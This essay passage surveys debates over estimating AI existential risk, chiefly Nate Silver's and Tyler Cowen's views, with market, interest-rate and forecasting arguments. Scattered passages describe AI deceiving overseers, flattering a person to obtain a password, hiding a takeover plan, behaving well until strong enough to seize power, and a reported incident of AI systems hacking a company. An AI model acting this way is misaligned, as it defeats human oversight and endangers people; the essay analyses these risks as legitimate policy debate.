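The period an estimate covers matters as much as the definition of doom. Speaking off the cuff to Wiblin, Silver recalled the philosopher Toby Ord as giving civilisation a 1-in-6 chance of destroying itself every decade. Ord's figure, from his book *The Precipice* (2020), is 1 in 6 for a whole century, and it covers every kind of existential risk; for AI alone he gives 1 in 10. A 1-in-6 risk every decade would leave humanity a (5/6)¹⁰, or 16 percent, chance of surviving the century, compared with 83 percent if the 1-in-6 risk covers the whole century.

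### From doubt to alarm

Silver was doubtful about superintelligence when he first talked to Cowen in 2024, but a year later, around the time of the paperback edition, his p(doom) had risen.

In between, Silver had looked closely at *AI 2027*, one of the most detailed accounts of how doom could come about. Published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, it describes AI taking over AI research and, in one of two endings, wiping out humanity. Silver discussed it on *Risky Business*, the podcast he hosts with the writer and poker player Maria Konnikova. According to Pushkin, the show's publisher, he had given the group feedback on an early draft and told listeners what he saw as the report's "central flaw".

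The two hosts later interviewed Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Risky Business' *Society is betting on AI*, Soares calls for a complete stop to AI development. The book's title puts the second guess in the formula, the chance of doom from superintelligence, close to 100 percent, while Silver's chart puts it at 50. Someone who accepts Silver's figure could still agree with Soares that nobody should build superintelligence, since few people would accept even odds on human survival.

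That September, Silver told ChinaTalk that he still didn't take superhuman general intelligence for granted, though he knew that some well-informed people did. He said language models are good partly because they train on human data and feedback. As he had with Cowen, he questioned whether success in mathematics would carry over to subjects such as politics. He found AI superhuman at some tasks and "dumb as rocks" at others.

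He also said that, as he understood it, AI companies talked a lot about superintelligence but put little effort into working out what the world would look like in five or ten years.

By November 2026 this mild criticism had become an attack. On the 24th Silver published *AI is moving way too fast*, a newsletter that he said in a note on Substack (2026) doesn't mince words. In the passage he quoted there, he calls the situation "increasingly unhinged" and says it seems "insane" to him that OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs are racing toward "recursive superintelligence" without a "confident plan to control it", let alone one to align it with broader human interests. "Recursive" refers to AI that helps to build better AI, which then does the same.

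After two years of doubting whether superintelligence was coming, Silver was now writing about it as something companies were racing to build. In the illustrative arithmetic above, raising the chance of level 10 from 20 to 50 percent would by itself raise p(doom) from 10 to 25 percent. His remark about control is also relevant to the other guess, the chance of doom at level 10, because a developer with no reliable plan has little basis for claiming even odds of avoiding catastrophe.

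Silver's strong language doesn't prove that his p(doom) is now high. Even a 5 percent risk would make the AI race look insane, since airlines would ground any aircraft with a far smaller chance of crashing. His judgement of the labs depends less on the exact probability than on whether slowing down would reduce it and how much the world would lose by waiting.

Some commenters on Silver Bulletin doubt that AI will advance so quickly. One argues that software is unusually easy to automate because so much well-documented code is public, and that progress should be slower in materials science, which has nothing comparable. Another objects to the claim that earlier models "mostly coded" their successors, since developers train models rather than code them. A third suspects the AI companies of behaving like Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company, but concedes that this is a little extreme.

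The point about software is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform every industry at once. It is less reassuring about recursive improvement, because AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments. Coding alone can achieve only so much, though, since training also requires chips, data and time.

### Misaligned AI, misuse and concentrated power

The November passage is mainly about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend and can't correct. The deliberate misuse that Silver stressed to Cowen in 2025 is a different danger. Better control of AI would help against both, but a system that perfectly obeys its user would still help a user who wants a weapon.

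Silver is sceptical that a misaligned AI could gain power by persuading people to hand it over. He told ChinaTalk that people will distrust what AI writes and adapt to its tricks. For example, an AI could learn which fundraising emails get the most replies, but once people have seen the same message about Nancy Pelosi 50 or 100 times, they stop responding or turn against it.

That argument is convincing for mass messaging, where many senders compete for the attention of people who are used to such messages. It is much less convincing for a long private conversation with one person. In the same interview, Silver worried that people would treat AI as an oracle, and he gave a counterexample to his own argument when he mentioned users whom ChatGPT had encouraged to believe they had discovered a new law of physics. An AI that can do that by flattery may not need to persuade the whole public if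 it can persuade someone who has the password it needs.

Another worry is that power could become concentrated if a company keeps full control of a superintelligent AI and uses it only for its own benefit. Controlling AI is therefore a separate task from aligning it with "broader human interests." Silver's definition of doom includes dystopia, so it could cover this kind of outcome even if nobody dies.

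Silver had earlier told ChinaTalk that the world's richest people roughly double their wealth every decade after inflation. At that rate, it grows eightfold in 30 years. He thought this might give a few individuals more influence over history, and he found it amazing that Americans still entrust so much to one president. He wasn't talking about AI, but AI could make the trend worse if it replaced many of the workers and officials whose cooperation powerful people now need.

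Silver expects a political fight over AI even if there is no catastrophe. Early in 2026 he published *The singularity won't be gentle*, on the political upheaval AI could bring. Its title contradicts that of a 2025 essay by Altman, *The Gentle Singularity*. A few months earlier Silver had said that politics and international relations were among the fields most resistant to AI. The two claims are compatible, because AI can upset politics without being good at it. In *Why does everyone hate data centers?*, a 2026 conversation with the writer Jasmine Sun, he described Silicon Valley as out of touch with the rest of the country's concerns and said that a lot gets lost in translation when the industry discusses AI policy.

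## Why does Cowen distrust estimates of AI doom?

Cowen doubts that anyone can tell where AI will lead. He also thinks that people who fear extinction have neither modelled the risk properly nor put money behind their view. He doesn't dispute that AI will change the world, and in 2026 he joined Paul Krugman, Joseph Stiglitz and hundreds of others in signing a statement, discussed on a Cato Institute podcast, that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years.

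Cowen's doubts predate most of the public debate. New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI [color him skeptical]* (2023) quotes a talk on effective altruism he gave at the University of St Andrews in December 2022, in which he wondered how the fear that AI would "pulp us into paperclips" had become intertwined with the movement's work against malaria. The paperclips come from a thought experiment about an AI that is told to make them and uses up the whole world doing so.

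### The essay of March 2023

Cowen made his main argument on Marginal Revolution in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, which The Free Press republished in May 2023. Cowen (2023) begins by observing that since roughly the Second World War, American dominance has kept Americans fairly safe and there has been no radical technological change. He writes that people who have known nothing else live in a bubble "outside of history". In his view, AI is now bringing radical technological change, and the conflicts over Ukraine and Taiwan may end American dominance.

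He then argues that nobody can predict the long-run effects of a radical technology. When printing began, no one foresaw the scientific and industrial revolutions it would help cause, or that it would spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Cowen would still choose the printing press "in a heartbeat". He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI and considers every specific scenario unlikely, including extinction.

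Cowen also argues that thoughtful people become pessimistic because a catastrophe is easier to describe than a good future. Destroying things is easier than creating them, and a good future depends on many parts fitting together in ways nobody can picture yet. In his view, the longer people reason about AI from a blank slate, the worse it looks to them. He is especially wary of nine-part arguments built from concepts that first appeared years ago on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum.

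Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to go from "we have literally no idea how it could go" to "it'll be fine". Alexander says people made the same mistake for years about when AI would arrive. They didn't know the date, so they assumed it was far off, and then AI progressed faster than most of them expected.

Cowen predicts that the good will "considerably outweigh the bad", though he doesn't say that all will certainly be well. Agnosticism can't support that forecast. The record of fire and the printing press might, but then he is reasoning from past inventions. A critic can ask whether AI is enough like them, since none of them could make plans or act without a person.

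Cowen's claim that every scenario is unlikely also doesn't show that doom is unlikely. Suppose there are 100 possible futures, each with a 1 percent chance. If ten of them end in extinction, p(doom) is 10 percent, and if 50 do, it is 50 percent. The claim is a good objection to detailed stories such as *AI 2027*, since events will almost certainly not happen exactly as described. It is a much weaker objection to Mowshowitz's argument that competition would push people to hand power to AIs, because that pressure could exist in many different futures. Similarly, an engineer can warn that a reactor design may melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to civilisation.

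Cowen anticipates being asked whether he would board a plane with no idea whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the old stability is ending anyway. In his view, people can have upheaval with the benefits of AI, including help against other existential risks, or upheaval without them. This is a fair answer to anyone who hopes to preserve the world of 2019, but it doesn't address those who want the same technology to arrive more slowly, with more time for testing. Cowen does support alignment work and has funded some through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

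Since then he has made more specific and fairly calm forecasts. He told an audience in New York in May 2026 that AI "will not bring mass unemployment" but will change most jobs, and Fortune (2026) reports that he sees adjusting to these changes as the larger problem. According to a keynote summary in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he predicts that "human bottlenecks" will limit the increase in annual economic growth to about half a percentage point, from 2 percent to 2.5. After 30 years, that would make the economy about 16 percent larger than it would otherwise be. In an interview with The Point, quoted in Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he said he had "never been convinced" that AI would destroy the world.

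Bottlenecks are a good reason to expect slow growth, because hospitals, regulators and managers take years to change how they work. Bottlenecks offer less protection against attacks, because someone using AI to break into a power company doesn't need the company to adopt anything.

### The demand for a model

In May 2023, Cowen said on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast, that he had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI is supposed to end the world. Epidemiologists and climate scientists have plenty of models that anyone can inspect and test against data, but he said he had found none for AI and extinction after some 20 years of serious discussion. He invited people worried about AI to "join the discourse of science" by publishing their assumptions. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical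 model' for AI X-Risk*, reproduces the relevant passages.

One commenter on the post had built a simple model in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then alignment collapses once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. The commenter sent it to Cowen, and the two agreed that it was cool but wasn't evidence.

Another commenter pointed to a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith and guessed that Cowen wouldn't like it. The model is conjunctive because it multiplies the probabilities of a chain of steps that must all happen. Such models are very sensitive to their inputs. With six steps at 60 percent each, the risk is about 5 percent (0.6⁶), but at 80 percent each, it is about 26 percent (0.8⁶). The commenter also thought the conjunctive form was a poor fit for AI risk. A chain describes one route to catastrophe, and if there are several routes, each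 adds to the total risk.

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner have since written *The Economics of p(doom)*, which combines scenarios of existential risk with scenarios of economic growth. They define p(doom) as the chance of human extinction once superintelligent AI has arrived, so it doesn't account for the chance that such AI never arrives. James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter Faster, Please!, took the paper's message to be "Shut it down."

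Models of AI doom now exist, but Cowen can still say that nobody has tested one properly. Epidemiologists could compare a COVID forecast with the case count a few weeks later, but a model of extinction can be checked only in parts, such as its assumptions about how fast AI improves or how often it deceives its overseers.

A third commenter objected that modelling AI risk at this stage would be "pretense of knowledge". The phrase is from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who doubted that experts could know enough to plan an economy. Cowen had himself invoked Hayek two months earlier against predictions about AI. His warning against an "illusion of predictability" is in tension with his complaint that nobody has written down the equations. He could reply that a model is useful for exposing assumptions, even if its output is unreliable. But optimists have no tested model of a world with superintelligence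 either, so by that standard their confidence also needs a better basis.

### Why don't the worried bet on a crash?

Cowen also argues that if AI is likely to cause a disaster, people who see it coming should be able to profit by shorting the market (betting that prices will fall). Climateer Investing's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reprints a November 2024 reply to this argument. The reply's author reads Cowen as implying that worriers who don't short the market can't be very serious.

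Cowen returned to the subject in August 2026, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*, after the writer Tom Chivers objected. Chivers expects AI to boost the economy enormously, in which case shorting would lose money. He also sees a small but real chance that AI kills everyone, in which case shorting would be pointless.

Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, and this affects prices as well as motives. A contract that pays $1 million upon extinction would be worthless whether the chance was 1 percent or 50 percent, because nobody would be alive to spend the money. A low price for insurance against doom therefore doesn't show that investors consider doom unlikely.

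Cowen answers that most bad scenarios pass through a stage of "great worry and catastrophe" in which markets fall while people are still alive. He recommends keeping ordinary investments and spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on out-of-the-money puts. A put is the right to sell something at a fixed price, and it is "out of the money" when that price is below the current one. Suppose a share index stands at 100, and the right to sell it at 70 any time in the next year costs 1. If the index falls to 40, the put is worth 30, so $5,000 of puts would pay $150,000. If there is no crash, the buyer loses the $5,000.

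At those made-up prices, the bet breaks even if the chance of such a crash is one in 30 each year. Someone who puts it at 10 percent over a decade, or about 1 percent a year, could expect to get back roughly 30 cents for every dollar spent. Cowen would call that insurance, which people reasonably buy at a loss. But insurance is worth buying only if the payout will help, and $150,000 may not help during an AI takeover. Chivers can consistently hold his view and decline the bet, though declining is much harder to explain for someone who expects a visible collapse within five years.

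Some worriers argue that there would be no warning stage, because AIs would already control the infrastructure by the time anyone was alarmed. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen points out that the person making this argument is already alarmed. He says that other people and the markets will notice too if the evidence is going to mount, and asks how the worrier can be so sure if it isn't. He concedes that put options are useless if the world ends suddenly, but adds that buyers who paid for them out of savings would die without having consumed any less.

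This challenge is strong against people who are certain of a sudden end, but weaker against those who put the chance at 10 percent. They can reach that estimate from a general argument, for example that an AI planning a takeover would have every reason to hide it. Investors might also misread the warnings. An AI that breaks into a well-defended network is dangerous, but the break-in also shows how capable the product is, and could raise the share price of the company that made it.

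The journalist Matthew Yglesias develops this second point in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026). He says that people worried about AI have mostly advised him to buy shares, starting with the chipmaker Nvidia. They believe that AI will be transformative and that it might kill everyone, but the first belief matters more to an investor. If AI has an 80 percent chance of doubling the value of companies and a 20 percent chance of ending the world, a $100 share is worth 0.8 × $200 + 0.2 × $0, or $160, before any allowance for interest, so share prices would rise sharply despite the high p(doom).

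Cowen gives little credit for such purchases, because people can be completely wrong about AI and still earn a normal return on shares. "It is your shorts," he writes, that "reveal your true soul." Yglesias admits it is a little embarrassing that the portfolios of people worried about AI look just like those of optimists. Because of that similarity, profits on Nvidia are no evidence for doom. But people have many sensible reasons not to hold a short position, so the lack of one is poor evidence against doom.

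Cowen ends the August post by suggesting a psychological reason for the worry. He imagines worriers dismissing $100 billion in extra cybersecurity costs as too mundane, because the bigger fear holds their group together. He says he generally dislikes this kind of analysis. Like his remark about polyamory, it can't show that the worriers are wrong.

### What interest rates could show

Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, avoid some of these problems, because expecting either a good or a bad outcome from AI raises them. People save to consume later. If they expect to be far richer in ten years, an extra dollar then will matter less to them than a dollar now. If they expect to be dead, it won't matter at all. Either way, they save less and borrow more, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

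A standard formula from growth theory, with a term added for extinction, makes this more exact:

r ≈ ρ + m + γg.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, m is the yearly chance that everyone dies, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. In the table, ρ is 1 percent and γ is 1.

| What investors expect | g | m | r |
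|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 2% | 0 | 3% |
| Cowen's modest AI boost | 2.5% | 0 | 3.5% |
| An AI boom | 10% | 0 | 11% |
| Ordinary growth, 10% risk of extinction over a decade | 2% | about 1% | about 4% |
| Ordinary growth, 40% risk of extinction over a decade | 2% | about 5% | about 8% |

Low long-term rates would thus suggest that investors expect neither a boom nor a catastrophe. High rates would be ambiguous, since either expectation could cause them. A p(doom) of 10 percent would be almost impossible to detect in rates, because heavy government borrowing can also move them by a percentage point. Rates also reflect only what investors believe, and investors may be wrong.

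People worried about AI doom have a better bet than puts on shares. Bond prices fall when interest rates rise, so someone who thinks the market has overlooked transformative AI can short long-term bonds and profit when other investors change their minds, well before any catastrophe. Another option is to borrow at a fixed rate and spend the money now, which pays off even if catastrophe comes without warning. Both strategies can lead to large losses if AI turns out to be less transformative than expected.

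### Freedom, the state and China

According to the EconTalk episode description he reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), Cowen also argues that people worried about AI doom are too willing to "reduce freedom and empower the state" over a risk that is far from certain.

How much weight this deserves depends on the policy. To enforce the worldwide halt Soares wants, governments would probably have to track advanced chips and inspect data centres everywhere, and they might not give up those powers. Requiring a few very large companies to admit outside auditors would barely restrict ordinary people's freedom. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify inaction, since governments regulate aircraft and reactors to prevent accidents that will probably never happen. A company or government in sole control of a superintelligence would also be a threat to liberty.

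Cowen's argument about China is harder to rebut. In the 2023 essay he wrote that if America waited, the world might get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and that he saw no realistic prospect of international cooperation. He held to this view in a March 2026 column, *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*. According to the summary on The Free Press' *Tyler Cowen* page, government brakes on AI are tempting, but America's enemies won't apply them.

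That September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the leading AI developers to slow down so that oversight could catch up. He was responding to an incident in which OpenAI's systems hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Stephen Downes (2026), who writes about learning technology, quotes Amodei's fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AIs could take over "the entire internet" and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Downes isn't convinced that the proposed measures would deal with the danger. He cites Anthropic's own earlier view that if one lab paused alone, it would mainly change who was in front.

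Anthropic and Cowen both think a lone pause mostly helps rivals, but they disagree about whether rivals can be persuaded to pause together. Cowen is pessimistic because of the war in Ukraine and the failures of the World Trade Organization and the United Nations. Those are fair examples, but the United States and the Soviet Union did agree to limit nuclear weapons during the Cold War, when each feared what the other might do with them. The hack is also relevant to Cowen's financial argument. It was the kind of public warning he said would come before any catastrophe, and the damage Amodei fears from the next hack is larger than the $100 billion that Cowen thinks worriers find too dull.

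### Is p(doom) a meaningful number?

Tim Harford, an economist and columnist, is also doubtful about p(doom) but doesn't share Cowen's confidence that AI will turn out well. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) begins with a post by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Harford also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called 10 percent "not unreasonable" and added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

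Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions was to define the event, set a deadline and wait. Harford notes that waiting isn't a satisfactory way to test a forecast of human extinction. If humanity survives, a forecast of 5 percent gets a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.05², or 0.0025. A forecast of 50 percent gets 0.25, which is a hundred times worse. If humanity dies out, nobody is left to calculate the scores. The lowest estimate therefore gets the best score whenever anyone is alive to calculate it, whatever the risk really was.

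Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that tries to get around this problem. It uses AI forecasters to estimate the chance of AI disasters of various sizes, from those that kill a thousand people or cost a billion pounds to those that kill a tenth of humanity. People can check the forecasts of small disasters, and a good record on those would be some reason to trust the forecasts of large ones. According to Harford, the AI forecasters give AI less than a 0.5 percent chance of killing around a billion people by 2030, and less than a 5 percent chance by 2050. Hubinger's figure is more than twice the 2050 estimate, even though it is for a far worse event in less than half the time.

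The method works best if large disasters are bigger versions of small ones, which is plausible for cyberattacks and engineered diseases. But an AI that behaved well until it was strong enough to take over would leave no earlier, smaller disasters to learn from.

Harford also asks what such forecasts are for, and answers that some are small talk and others are bids for attention. He thinks the AI industry has succeeded in getting attention, and that this has led people to neglect dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the more cynical theory that AI companies invented the danger for profit. He points out that their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts outside the industry are just as worried.

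Even an accurate forecast can be useless. Harford recalls a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully projected world demand for computing power but didn't ask what kind of machine would supply it. They could have got the total right and still failed to foresee the laptop. Similarly, two people may both have a p(doom) of 10 percent, though one fears engineered viruses and the other fears an AI that seizes power. They would want different precautions, but they wouldn't learn that by comparing their estimates.

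But refusing to give a number also causes problems. Cowen calls existential risk from AI "a distant possibility", which could mean one chance in ten or one in a million. A one-in-ten risk would justify giving up a lot of growth to slow AI down, while a one-in-a-million risk would justify giving up very little. Tetlock began asking experts for probabilities because phrases like Cowen's can't be proved wrong.
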